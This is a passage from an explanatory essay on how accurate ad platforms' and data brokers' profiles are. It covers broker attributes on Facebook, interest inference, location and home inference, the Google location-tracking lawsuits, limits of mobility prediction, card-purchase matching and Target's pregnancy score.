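Until October 2018, Facebook let advertisers choose audiences using records from brokers such as Acxiom, Experian and Datalogix. In April 2017, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (*Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, 2019) copied the list of broker-supplied attributes from Facebook's ad-buying interface. The list is among the most informative segment lists that outsiders have obtained, because Facebook attached a user count to every entry.

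The American list had 507 broker attributes, and 90.5% of the US accounts that advertisers could reach had at least one of them. The list included nine bands of liquid assets, from under $25,000 (23 million people) to over $3 million (2.7 million). Facebook listed 24 million people as buyers of children's cereals and 43 million as buyers of over-the-counter medication. Brokers' own catalogues went further, with entries for divorces, ailments and medications. These lists show what companies offered for sale, but not how many people in an audience actually had the attribute it was sold under.

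The page where Facebook users could see their ad preferences left out everything that came from brokers, so the researchers used Facebook's ad targeting to reveal it. Volunteers liked the study's Facebook page, which let the researchers aim ads at them alone. The researchers then bought a separate ad for each of the 507 attributes, and each ad could reach only those volunteers whose Facebook profiles included that attribute. The ad's text looked harmless but contained a code number, which a browser extension translated back into the attribute. The volunteers then rated the attributes that the ads had revealed.

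By the end, 183 people had rated 1,432 broker attributes. They called 41% completely accurate and 41% "not at all accurate", with the rest in between. Accuracy varied by subject and had little to do with coverage:

| Subject of broker attribute | US users covered | Completely accurate | Not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 87% | 48% | 26% |
| Income, net worth, liquid assets | 77% (income) | 26% | 47% |
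| Home ownership, type, value | 72% (ownership) | 50% | 42% |
| Cars | 69% | 27% | 61% |
| Investments | 40% | 26% | 56% |

Purchase labels may have been the most accurate because brokers often get them directly from shops' loyalty-card schemes. Some of the errors in other categories were small, such as an income band slightly too high, but the records also described one unemployed student as a top-level executive and several non-drinkers as likely buyers of alcohol. Old data explains only some of the errors, as 24% of the broker attributes that people rated less than completely accurate had probably been true of them earlier.

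The sample was small and young, with nobody over 64, and the figures for income and investments are each based on about 50 ratings. A bug also made the extension miss some ads. But the study covered several brokers at once and recorded what had reached the ad platform. Since Facebook matched people to brokers' records by hashed phone numbers and e-mail addresses, Venkatadri and colleagues argue that most of the errors came from the brokers.

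### How scrolling becomes an interest

Most profiles consist mainly of interests. In the 2024 audit, the median person had 317 interests on Facebook, 230 on Twitter, 67 on LinkedIn and 43 on Google, and one participant had 2,146 in all.

Aafaq Sabir and colleagues at North Carolina State University traced how Facebook assigns interests to users. They opened 14 new accounts, controlled all the accounts' activity, and watched which interests appeared. Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to assign an interest, according to NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* (2022). The researchers judged 33% of the resulting interests inaccurate or irrelevant. Because the accounts didn't belong to real users, the experiment is better evidence of what triggers an interest than of how often interests are wrong for ordinary users. The team therefore also asked 146 real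 users, who rejected 29% of the interests on their lists.

Facebook appeared to register the topic of an activity without the person's attitude to it. Sabir gives the example of someone who posts about how much they dislike green cheese and then gets ads for it. The label "green cheese" is correct as a record of behaviour, because the person did write about it, but it is false if read as a claim about what they like. Nor does it establish what food they have at home.

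Recent browsing explains little of what is in these profiles. In *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues collected the interest profiles that Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate, held on 220 people in the US and Pakistan, and 100 days of the participants' browsing history. For the median person, recent browsing could account for less than 9% of the interests held by Facebook and by each broker. Browsing and searches together could account for 45% of Google's. The rest presumably came from older activity, other devices or bought data. The companies' profiles of the same person also differed. Facebook's typically had a 59–76% overlap with the others because they were so large, but those of Google, BlueKai and eXelate typically overlapped with one another by 25% or less.

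### Why audits of the same lists disagree

Four studies asked people about the interests on their ad-preference pages and got results that look incompatible:

| Study | Whose labels | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatadri and colleagues | Facebook | How accurate is this? | 52% completely, 25% not at all |
| NC State | Facebook | Is this an interest of yours? | 29% no |
| Bashir and colleagues | Google, Facebook, eXelate | How relevant is this to you? | 27% strong interest |
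| Caravaca and colleagues | Facebook | How relevant, from one to five stars? | 39% four or five stars, 44% one or two |

The studies disagree mostly because they ask different questions and use different cut-offs. A person who watches one football match a year might call "football" accurate and accept it as an interest, but give it two stars for relevance. So 27% and 71% can both be fair summaries of how well similar lists fit people. Comparing companies requires figures from one study that asked the same question about each. In the 2024 audit, the companies differed very little, with participants giving four or five stars to 42% of LinkedIn's labels, 40% of Google's, 39% of Facebook's and 37% of Twitter's.

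Relevance also doesn't show whether a profile is right about an offline fact. A tenant who is saving for a flat may find "home ownership" highly relevant, but the label "homeowner" is still false. Advertisers care mostly about the tenant's interest, while a lender or an investigator would care whether the tenant owns a home. None of the four results in the table measures the share of people's circumstances that a platform has right.

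Broad labels score well with almost any method. The brokers' "interested in sports" audience was 87% correct partly because the definition included anyone who plays, follows or attends any sport, which covers two thirds of Australians. To compare with the platforms' profiles, Caravaca and colleagues built a deliberately simple profile of each person by listing the 25 most common topics among the websites they had visited in two months. Participants rated 47% of those topics relevant, more than for any platform. The researchers take this as a sign that platforms profile people badly, but some of the difference may arise because the 25 topics were broad and so easier to guess. The audit also found that interests with larger audiences get better ratings.

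Platforms and brokers also have little reason to remove people from lists where they don't belong. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an advertising agency, told the news site The Record (*'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*) that she had seen the same person in a segment of likely Republican donors and another of likely Democratic donors. She points out that a company can sell that person's attention twice.

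### Sensitive labels

Caravaca and colleagues report from their group's earlier work that Facebook had assigned interests related to sensitive matters, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, to 43% of people in the EU and 22% of people worldwide. Nobody checked whether these labels were true. It is also unclear what would make one true, since an interest in a disease could belong to a patient, a nurse, a student or the daughter of someone who is ill.

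Bashir and colleagues quote Google's policy, which was not to show ads based on sensitive information such as religion, sexual orientation or health. They cite two audits in which Google still appeared to infer sensitive attributes and let advertisers use them to target people, without listing them on the page that users could see. If so, anyone who relied on that page would have missed some of the most important inferences. The sections on health and relationships cover what platforms can establish about each.

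### Could the ranking model hold better information than the labels?

A serious objection to all of these audits is that the labels are separate from the model that estimates what each person will click or buy. That model might represent people's lives much better than a bloated list of interests suggests.

Caravaca and colleagues conclude in their 2024 audit that platforms can tell which of a person's labels are relevant and don't disclose it. The audit provides some evidence for this. Its extension collected 1,477 interest-targeted ads, and participants rated the interests behind those ads more highly than the full set of interests on their lists. On Facebook, 62% of the interests used in ads got four or five stars, compared with 39% of all interests. The shares were 50% and 42% on LinkedIn, and 62% and 37% on Twitter, though the paper elsewhere gives the second Twitter figure as 46%.

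That is plausible, but advertisers could produce the same pattern by favouring popular interests, which get higher ratings anyway. On Facebook, the median interest used in an ad had an audience of 180 million people, compared with 50 million for the median interest on participants' lists. The study doesn't separate the effect of advertisers' choices from any ranking by the platform.

The objection is right that these audits measure only the labels companies chose to display or sell. Both Facebook and Google seem to have left important labels off the pages they showed to users, so a platform could work out more about people than its poor labels show. That doesn't mean the hidden model is accurate about offline facts, since a model can get much better at predicting clicks without being right about who owns a house. Researchers have tried to test this indirectly by recovering personal traits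 from the ads people receive, which a later section covers.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added little about the accuracy of platforms' profiles. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, report that ad platforms publish no estimates of how accurate their demographic labels are and that outside audits conflict. They cite three audits, those of Tschantz, Venkatadri and Sabir, published between 2018 and 2022. Only one of these covers Google, and it relies on answers from 2014.

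In Corpus and Koenecke's project, a US state agency wanted its Google ads about help for small businesses to reach men and women equally. It could judge this only by Google's labels of male, female and unknown, and Google doesn't let advertisers target the unknown group separately. Corpus and Koenecke tested how their results would change under different assumptions about the unknown users' gender, but they had to take Google's labels for everyone else as given.

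They also write that brokers' demographic labels have proved worse than a coin flip. The two studies they cite don't support a claim that strong. One is the 2019 gender test, whose 50% baseline is doubtful. The other mostly covered purchases, cars and finances, where a label can have many values, so a coin flip is the wrong baseline.

Newer evidence on brokers is thin. Neumann told The Record in 2024 that the quality of many brokers' profiles showed "no improvement over what we measured eight years ago". In the same article, Jordan Abbott, Acxiom's chief privacy officer, calls the company's inferences "informed guesses". *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a study of how brokers respond to Californians who ask for their own data, found that four brokers returned vague profiles with several age ranges for one person or contradictory interests. Two of them wrongly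 implied that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. This check covered very few people, so it shows that such errors persist but not how common they are.

*Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) examined a trade in which accuracy should be easy, because people supply their own details. The researchers bought 396 "leads" from three sellers. Each lead held the details of someone who had filled in a web form to get health insurance quotes. The fields on offer included pregnancy, prescriptions and medical conditions. Two of the sellers offered medical conditions, but that field was empty in all 304 of their leads.

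Other fields contained data that nobody had supplied. The seller QuoteWizard provided height and weight although its form never asked for them, and about 80% of its leads were listed as 65 inches tall and 175 pounds. When the researchers filled in the form themselves and bought their own lead for $4, it had the same false height and weight, but everything they had entered was correct. Another seller, Aged Lead Store, listed the same height and weight for all 200 of its leads and marked every person as married. An audit that asked those 200 people about their marital status might find the label right for a respectable share of them, but the lift would be exactly 1 because everyone had the same label.

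## How much do platforms know about where people are and where they will go?

A phone can measure its owner's location, unlike most of the traits in a stored profile, so an app with permission to use GPS doesn't have to guess it. But companies also estimate locations they haven't measured, work out which of a person's regular stops is home, and sometimes try to predict where the person will go next.

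| | Source | Usual detail | Type of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded position | GPS, nearby Wi-Fi | A building | Record |
| Estimated position | Internet (IP) address, friends' addresses | A town or city | Inference |
| Home and workplace | Repeated positions | A building, if the positions are precise | Inference |
| Next place | Past movements | Varies | Forecast |

### From positions to a home

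In *Consolidated Final Responses to the First, Second, and Third Civil Investigative Demands* (Cabou, 2020), Google's lawyer told Arizona's attorney general what signals the company uses to estimate where people are. A phone's GPS receiver calculates its position from satellites' radio signals. The phone can also scan for nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices and pick up the coordinates that a cell tower broadcasts. IP addresses are usually assigned in geographic blocks, so the address alone gives a rough location, though Google concedes that this method "can be quite inaccurate". Searches are a weaker hint, because someone who looks up the Eiffel Tower may be in Paris or may only be interested in it.

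Simple software can find a person's home from a few weeks of recorded positions. Suppose a phone reports its position for 28 nights. The software keeps the points from midnight to 5 a.m., treats points within 50 metres of each other as one place, and counts the nights spent at each. If the phone spent 21 nights at a house on Elm Street, five at a flat across town and two at a hotel, the software picks the house as the home. The same method, applied to weekday office hours, finds a workplace.

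This works for most people because most people sleep at home at night. It swaps a night-shift nurse's home and workplace, and when someone moves out after a separation, it still labels the old address as home for weeks because that address has the highest count.

The result is an address without a name, but linkage to a property register can supply the name. The FTC's complaint against the data broker Kochava describes using a sample of the company's data to trace one phone from a women's reproductive health clinic to a single-family house.

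Google inferred where its own users lived and worked. The Arizona Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2021) quotes an internal document about a system that "infers work/home locations", "even if the user has since turned off location history". Jack Menzel, a Google vice president who had run the Maps product, testified that a user could prevent this only by setting home and work to arbitrary places. According to the complaint, Google kept inferring both even when someone turned off all the location settings on a phone. The remaining signals are mostly coarse, so these guesses may be much rougher than a street address. The public documents give no figure for how often Google was right.

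### Locating people who share no location

In *Find Me If You Can* (2010), Facebook researchers Backstrom, Sun and Marlow tested how well they could find someone's home from the homes of their friends. They had unusually good data to check their predictions against, because about 6% of Facebook's roughly 100 million US users had entered their home address. The researchers could convert about 3.5 million of these addresses to coordinates, and 2.9 million of those users had at least one friend with a known address.

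They began by measuring how friendship falls off with distance. The probability that two users *d* miles apart are friends came out at about

$$p(d) = 0.0019\,(d + 0.196)^{-1.05}$$

By this formula, a given person one mile away is about 100 times as likely to be a friend as a given person 100 miles away. To locate a user, the method treats each friend's home as a candidate location. For each candidate, it multiplies the probabilities of all the user's friendships if the user lived there and corrects for how many non-friends live nearby, then it picks the most likely candidate. If a user has two friends in one town and one in another town 100 miles away, the first town comes out about 100 times as likely. Averaging the friends' locations would do much worse, because it would place someone with ten friends in San Francisco and one in New York in Nevada.

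| Method | Placed within 25 miles of home |
|---|---|
| Home of a randomly chosen friend | 46.3% |
| IP lookup | 57.2% |
| Friends' homes, for users with 16 or more located friends | 67.5% |
| The same, with extra weight on recent contact | 69.1% |

The comparison slightly favors the friend method, because its best figures leave out people with few located friends. Across all 2.9 million users, IP lookup placed 68.4% within 50 miles, and the friend method placed 67.6%. In a harder test, Backstrom and colleagues hid three quarters of the addresses and tried to predict them all together. They placed 51.3% within 25 miles on the first pass and 57.4% after feeding their own predictions back in twice. A circle with a 25-mile radius covers nearly 2,000 square miles, so even a correct prediction only locates a person within a metropolitan area.

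A leading lookup service advertised that it could place 85% of US IP addresses within 25 miles, but IP lookup placed only 57.2% of users within that distance of their homes. Part of the gap may come from people logging in away from home. Outdated home addresses explain little of it, since the figure rose only to 58.5% among users who had updated theirs in the past 90 days.

Coarse locations are still good enough for local ads. Aleksandra Korolova, whose later audit of "See less" appears above, turned off every Facebook location control she could find, left her city off her profile and didn't check in to places. Gizmodo reported that she still saw ads aimed at people living near Santa Monica, where she lived, and at people who lived or had recently been near Los Angeles, where she worked. Her ads also changed when she was away from home. On a trip to Glacier National Park she got one for things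 to do in Montana, and a work trip to Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought one for a local ceramics school. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, Facebook explained some of the ads by saying she had been "recently near their business".

Korolova's account is one person's experience, but the ads followed her across the country, which is easier to explain by her IP address than by chance. Facebook wouldn't have needed to know her street. Its help pages listed "Where you connect to the Internet" among its sources, and in a December 2019 letter to two US senators the company confirmed that it still estimated people's locations, partly for ads, when they had turned location services off.

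Two other users, Brendan Lundy and Myriah Watkins, alleged in a 2018 lawsuit that Facebook did know more. They claimed that it started from the location estimate an IP address provides and then used "enhanced tracking methodologies" to pinpoint people more precisely, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Agrees To $37.5M Location Privacy Settlement*. The case ended in a settlement in which Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, so it did not establish how far a platform can sharpen an IP estimate. The fund was $37.5 million for some 70 million users, or about 54 cents each before costs. The judge had rejected an earlier version partly because that sum might be too small, as MediaPost's *Meta's $37.5 Million Location Privacy Settlement Advances* reports. The plaintiffs' law firm, Tycko & Zavareei, wrote in *TZ secures final approval of $37.5 million settlement in case against Facebook* (2024) that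 the practice "was found to contradict" Meta's terms, but approving a settlement involves no such finding.

### What the cases against Google revealed

The suits against Google, which mostly concern recorded positions, produced much better evidence because Arizona obtained internal documents and sworn testimony. Google's Location History setting kept a map of everywhere a user's devices went, and Google told people that with it off "the places you go are no longer stored". In August 2018 the Associated Press showed that a different setting, Web & App Activity, stored locations too. That setting was on by default and saved the user's position with each search or use of Maps. With Location History off, Google captured almost two dozen precise, time-stamped positions from the AP investigator's phone in eight hours, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's First Amended Petition*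 (2022).

How much detail Google kept under this setting changed twice. Cabou gives these levels:

| Period | Location stored with a user's activity |
|---|---|
| Before 2015 | A neighbourhood-sized area with enough users in it, such as 1,000 |
| 2015 to 2019 | The position the device supplied, which could be exact coordinates |
| From 2019 | A city-sized area, with a similar minimum number of users |

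According to an internal document quoted by the Arizona Attorney General, one reason for the 2015 change was "increasing Ads revenue". So Google expected precise locations to make ads more valuable, though the document doesn't include an estimate of how much.

Google's staff used the phrase "off means coarse" to sum up how the company treated people who switched off a device's location. People who opted out of personalised ads could still get ads aimed at their city or metropolitan area. One employee worried that this might look like concealment, because Google would be estimating a person's zip code while holding back very local ads "so that you don't freak out". If a company holds back very local ads, outsiders can't tell from the ads how precisely it has located people.

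Another document quoted in the complaint describes "the world's largest graph of people/places", which Google had built from Location History and a second source by inferring something about its users. The public copy blacks out the source's name and what Google inferred. Without those redactions, the sentence would probably be the most useful one in the file for judging Google's predictions.

The size of a settlement shows little about what a platform knows. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay a group of states $391.5 million. *Attorney General Josh Stein Reaches $391.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Google* (2022), from North Carolina's justice department, warns that even limited location data "can expose a person's identity", but it reports no test of what Google inferred about anyone. According to the court's *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval*, a separate class action covered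 about 247.7 million US mobile users who had Location History off, which indicates how many people the alleged collection reached but not how accurate it was.

The largest payment came in 2025, when Google agreed to give Texas $1.375 billion. The deal also covered claims about face recognition and private browsing, so the share for location is unknown. In January, a state appeals court had ruled that Google's ties to Texas were too weak for the state's location-tracking suit to go ahead there (Bloomberg Law, *Google Escapes Texas Suit Over Location Tracking, Search History*, 2025). Google said that the settlement, announced four months after the ruling, resolved "old claims" about policies it had long since changed (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases*, 2025). Some policies had changed. For example, since 2024 Google has been moving the map of places people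 visit from its own servers to their phones.

### The phone-carrier leak

A confidential Facebook presentation, leaked in 2019 and reviewed by The Intercept, describes "Actionable Insights", a programme that gave phone carriers and phone makers data gathered by Facebook's apps. About 100 companies in 50 countries took part. The data included people's locations, interests, devices, use of Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and how similar friends were to one another. It covered users as young as 13.

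The location data in the presentation was coarse. Partners saw maps of their customers by county and city, and a spokesperson "didn't think it goes more specific than zip code". The presentation called the data aggregated and anonymised. Facebook said the programme collected only data that its apps were already collecting.

In one case study, which went well beyond location, an advertiser outside the United States wanted to keep people with poor credit from seeing its offers. A data specialist used the programme's data to profile customers with good and bad credit, and the advertiser then targeted or excluded Facebook users who resembled them. The advertiser was inferring these users' credit from behaviour they shared with customers whose credit was known. Facebook replied that it had never "rated people's credit worthiness", but The Intercept points out that this doesn't rule out helping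 an advertiser do so. The case study was sales material, and The Intercept doesn't report how many of the excluded people had bad credit.

### Churchgoers and clinic visitors

Location brokers sell labels that appear to describe a person's beliefs or health. In 2024 the FTC announced settlements with four such companies. Its complaint against X-Mode describes custom audiences of people who had visited cardiology, endocrinology or gastroenterology offices around Columbus, Ohio. InMarket's roughly 2,000 audiences included "Christian church goers", "parents of preschoolers" and "wealthy and not healthy". Gravy Analytics sold lists of people who had attended events connected with medical conditions or places of worship, and Mobilewalla helped clients target pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers.

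Some of these labels only record visits. X-Mode's audience consists of phones that were at a cardiologist's office, so the label is correct if the location data is. The buyer makes the inference later, by assuming that the phone's owner is a heart patient. "Christian church goers" goes slightly further, because it describes a habit and a religion inferred from visits. "Wealthy and not healthy" doesn't correspond to any place, so someone must have inferred it from several facts.

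When a data broker infers people's traits from the places they visit, its error rate depends on how it counts visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 phones stop at a church in a month. Sixty belong to people who come every Sunday, 60 to people who worship there once a month, and 80 to people who came once to attend a concert, use a food bank or vote. If the broker labels all 200 owners as worshippers, it finds every worshipper, but only 60% of its labels are correct. Requiring three Sunday visits would make every label correct but miss half the worshippers. Location errors add to these mistakes. GPS is typically accurate to about five metres under open sky and less accurate indoors, so it may not distinguish a clinic from the dentist upstairs.

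The FTC argued that selling records of these visits exposes people to stigma, discrimination or violence, and the danger is greatest when the records are true. It didn't need to determine how accurate the labels were to make that case. The settlements are therefore good evidence that brokers held and sold records of sensitive visits, but poor evidence that brokers could tell what people believed or what health conditions they had.

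### Is movement 93% predictable?

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) contains the best-known figure on forecasting where people will go. The study used three months of phone records for 50,000 people, which showed the nearest cell tower whenever someone used the phone, to estimate how often an ideal algorithm could correctly predict a person's tower area for the next hour. The estimate, about 93%, is an upper limit calculated from the regularity of the records, and no algorithm in the study achieved it.

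The calculation starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A typical person moved among about 64 tower areas. If they chose at random each hour, the uncertainty would be log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Taking account of how often people visited each area, and in what order, cut it to about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between 1.7 equally likely places. A result called Fano's inequality then links the entropy *S* and the number of places *N* to the highest possible success rate Π:

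$$S = -\Pi\log_2\Pi-(1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)+(1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

With Π at 0.93 and *N* at 64, the right-hand side comes to 0.37 + 0.42, or about 0.8 bits.

Most of that 93% comes from people staying put or keeping to a routine. Song and colleagues found that guessing the place where a person was most often found at that hour of the week would be right about 70% of the time. A cruder rule can score higher. If a commuter goes to work in the morning and comes home in the evening, a program that always guesses "same place as an hour ago" is right for 22 hours out of 24, or 92%, but wrong both times the commuter goes anywhere.

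A later paper, *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2017), excluded the hours when people stay in one place. It used GPS traces from 604 people in Copenhagen to estimate how well a person's next location could be predicted, regardless of when they moved. The upper limit on prediction accuracy fell to 71%. Ikanovic and Mollgaard concluded that the earlier figures of over 90% mostly reflected people not moving.

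Visits to new places make people's movements even harder to predict. In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2018), Cuttone, Lehmann and González followed more than 400 people for three months to a year. Between 20% and 25% of the participants' moves were to places they hadn't been before, and they visited about 70% of all their destinations only once. A model that chooses only from a person's past places gets every first visit wrong.

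Friends' movements could help predict where someone will go, and Facebook is well placed to use them because it knows who people's friends are. Cho, Myers and Leskovec (2011), in *Friendship and Mobility*, estimated that social ties could explain 10% to 30% of movement, while periodic routine explained 50% to 70%. Friends mattered more for long trips. Newer methods haven't clearly solved the problem of predicting movement. Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets*, found that much of the success of deep-learning predictors came from test journeys that also appeared in their training data, and that they did poorly on journeys that didn't.

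At least one deployed next-place predictor has a published score. *A Taxi Order Dispatch Model Based on Combinatorial Optimization* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system at Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, that predicts a rider's destination when the app opens. The true destination was among its top three guesses 93% of the time, compared with 89% for the simpler model it replaced. This test is harder than Song's in that somebody opening a taxi app is usually about to move, but easier in that the system gets three guesses and people repeatedly take taxis to the same places.

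Meta and Google do not appear to have published a comparable figure. Facebook applied for a patent on predicting where users will go next from their own and other people's past movements, partly so that it could load content before they lost their connection. The application doesn't show that Facebook ever used the method.

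## How much do they know about what people buy?

Shops and card companies record most purchases, and ad platforms learn what people buy mainly by matching those records to their users. Companies have to predict only what the records don't show. For example, they estimate unreported sales, infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, or forecast that someone will soon switch car brands.

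### From the till to the ad account

A loyalty scheme links an e-mail address or phone number to otherwise anonymous purchases. The shop can upload those details in hashed form for an ad platform to match to its accounts. In 2015, Google introduced a tool for uploading customers' e-mail addresses, according to BusinessTech's *Google and Mastercard cut a secret ad deal to track retail sales* (2018), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Retailers found it hard to connect the addresses to their ads. Google also got sales data from data brokers, but it was imprecise or arrived too late.

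In 2017 Google added card records. Bloomberg reported, citing people who had worked on the deal, that Google had paid Mastercard millions of dollars for transaction data. Suppose a woman searches Google for "red lipstick", clicks on an ad and buys nothing, but later buys a red lipstick in a shop with her Mastercard. If she was logged in to Google and made the purchase within 30 days of her click, the sale counts towards the "Offline Revenue" column in the advertiser's report.

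Google said its partners gave it access to "approximately 70 percent" of US credit and debit cards. Mastercard-branded cards accounted for about a quarter of US card spending, so Google either had other partners or meant something else by the figure.

Google may have learned little about any one shopper from the arrangement. It said that its encryption kept it from seeing personal information from its partners' cards, and Mastercard said that it provided no individual transactions. Advertisers received only totals. To use invented numbers, a report might show that 1,000 people clicked on a lipstick ad and that 40 of them spent a total of $600 in the shop, without identifying the 40. Jules Polonetsky, who heads the Future Privacy Forum and whom Google briefed on the method, confirmed that neither side could see the other's data. His nonprofit takes money from 160 companies, including Google.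 If these descriptions are right, Google linked the purchases to ads without adding them to anyone's profile.

The ad agency iProspect reported that one client's measured return rose from $5.70 to $10.60 per dollar spent on ads once the card data was included. Counting shop sales that were missed before would produce such a jump even if nobody bought anything extra, and some of the people who clicked would have bought their lipstick without the ad.

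### Shop visits and sales that Google estimates

Since 2014 Google has told advertisers how many people visited a shop after clicking on an ad. It calculates visits from the phones of users who turned on Location History, according to Google's *New measurement innovations unlock more store visits data*. Most people who see an ad haven't turned it on, so Google uses a model to estimate visits for the whole group. Google's *About shop visit conversions* calls the results "modelled numbers". To check the model, Google asks some of the more than 10 million volunteers in its Opinion Rewards programme which shops they have visited, and compares their answers with the visits it predicted.

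In a simple version of the calculation, with invented numbers, 20,000 people each click a shoe shop's ad once, and 2,000 of them share their location history. Of those 2,000, 100 appear, from their phones' locations, to have entered the shop. Surveys suggest that 80% of such detections are right, which leaves 80 visits, or 4% of the people who share their location. Applying 4% to everyone who clicked gives 800 visits. Google can report that total without knowing which of the other 18,000 people went to the shop.

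The total's accuracy depends on whether people who share their location shop like people who don't. Google describes its thresholds for reporting visits as "strict, conservative", but that description doesn't show how often its estimates are wrong.

Google's measurement of shop sales involves more estimation. Google says one model predicts how many sales an ad influenced and another predicts their value. The count is based on the visit data, the surveys and Google's records of ad interactions. A "store sale" in an advertiser's report can therefore be an estimate, not a recorded purchase. Such totals can be accurate even if the model predicts poorly who bought what, because errors about individuals partly cancel out.

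### Target's pregnancy score

In 2002, two marketers at the US retail chain Target asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could use its large store of purchase records to work out that a customer was pregnant "even if she didn't want us to know". Birth records are usually public, so new parents hear from many retailers at once. Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors did. The reporter Charles Duhigg made the project famous in The New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012).

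Target already linked records on a large scale. It gave each shopper a code, called a Guest ID, and linked it to a record of each time the person used a credit card or coupon, got a refund, filled out a customer survey or visited the company's website. It could also buy data on events such as divorce and bankruptcy.

To infer pregnancy, Pole started with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had given their due dates, and compared their earlier purchases with those dates. Women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. In the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Purchases of scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls suggested that the birth was close. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate a due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in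 the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

The best-known number in the article comes from an example that a Target employee made up. Jenny Ward, aged 23, buys cocoa-butter lotion, a purse large enough to hold nappies, zinc and magnesium supplements, and a bright blue rug. There is, "say, an 87 percent chance" that she is pregnant. Duhigg doesn't give Pole's formula, but a simple method shows what it would take to reach 87%. Suppose that 5% of women like Jenny are pregnant, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that pregnant shoppers are five times as likely as others to buy the lotion, five times as likely to buy the purse and five times as likely to buy the supplements, while the rug makes no difference. The odds become

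$$\frac{1}{19} \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = \frac{125}{19} \approx 6.6$$

which is a probability of 87%. If pregnant shoppers are only three times as likely to buy each product, the probability is 59%. Multiplying in this way also assumes that the products are separate pieces of evidence. If some women buy both natural lotions and supplements whether or not they are pregnant, the method counts one habit twice and the true probability is lower.

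The registry was also a convenient but unrepresentative set of examples. Its members had told Target that they were pregnant, and they probably planned to buy baby things there. The score had to work on women who hadn't told Target and might be shopping for the baby somewhere else. Target could have measured recall by checking how many registry members the score would have identified without their registration. To measure precision, it would have needed to know which unregistered women on its list went on to have babies. Neither Pole nor Duhigg published a precision or a false-alarm rate.

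One figure comes from Pole himself, who described the work in a conference talk, *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data* (2010). According to the summary in Abbott Analytics' *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012), the model added about 30% to the number of women Target already knew to be pregnant from registries or their own disclosure. If Target already knew of 100,000 pregnant customers, the model gave it another 30,000 suspected ones. More than three quarters of the women on the combined list were therefore there because they had told Target. The 30% measures how many women the model added, not how many of them were pregnant. Pole could have raised it to 60% by accepting lower scores, but more of the added women would then not have been pregnant.

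### The father and the coupons

In the best-known part of the Target story, a man walked into a shop near Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs that Target had addressed to his daughter, who was still in high school. He asked whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father said he had since talked to his daughter and that she was due in August.

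The New York Times attributes this story to an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. The article doesn't name the father or the manager, and it offers no evidence that Pole's score triggered the mailing. Target told Duhigg that "almost all of your statements contain inaccurate information" and refused to say which ones.

Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to give the 2010 talk and later introduced Duhigg to him, also doubts that the score was involved. In Piatetsky's *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (2014), Siegel points out that Target disguised its baby offers by mixing in products such as lawn mowers and wineglasses, so the father shouldn't have noticed anything odd. But Target adopted the disguise only after test mailings had upset some women, and it could have sent the daughter's coupons before that. Target may have had two reasons for mixing the offers. A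 Target executive told Duhigg that the purpose was to avoid spooking pregnant women, while Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky also quotes, says Target knew many of the booklets would go to women who weren't pregnant.

Even if the scene happened exactly as described, it would be almost no evidence about the score. Medium's *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) argues that coupons sent at random could have produced the same scene. If Target had mailed baby coupons to 10,000 randomly chosen schoolgirls, 1% of whom were pregnant, 100 pregnant girls would have received them, and the story requires only one of their fathers to be surprised. The other 9,900 families could only have told a reporter that the coupons were wrong.

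Duhigg tested the system by adding some pacifiers to his shopping at a Minneapolis Target. He got no baby offers and decided that Target's computers had detected that he was on a business trip. Baby offers would presumably have impressed him too, so probably neither result would have counted against the score.

### Facebook's "loyalty prediction"

Pole's score was meant to detect a pregnancy that had already begun, but Facebook offered to predict people's future behavior for advertisers. The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* describes the offer, which appeared in a confidential document that leaked in 2018. The service, called "loyalty prediction", would search Facebook's 2 billion users for millions of people "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor. An advertiser could then aim ads at them before they switched.

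The document doesn't specify everything that went into the forecast. It mentions location, device information, Wi-Fi details, video viewing, interests and friendships, including how similar people are to their friends. Facebook's presentation to phone carriers has nearly the same list. The document also says Facebook used gradient-boosted decision trees for advertising. This kind of model adds up the results of many small flowcharts, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One flowchart might split people by whether their phone is over two years old, and then by whether any close friends have recently changed their brand of phone.

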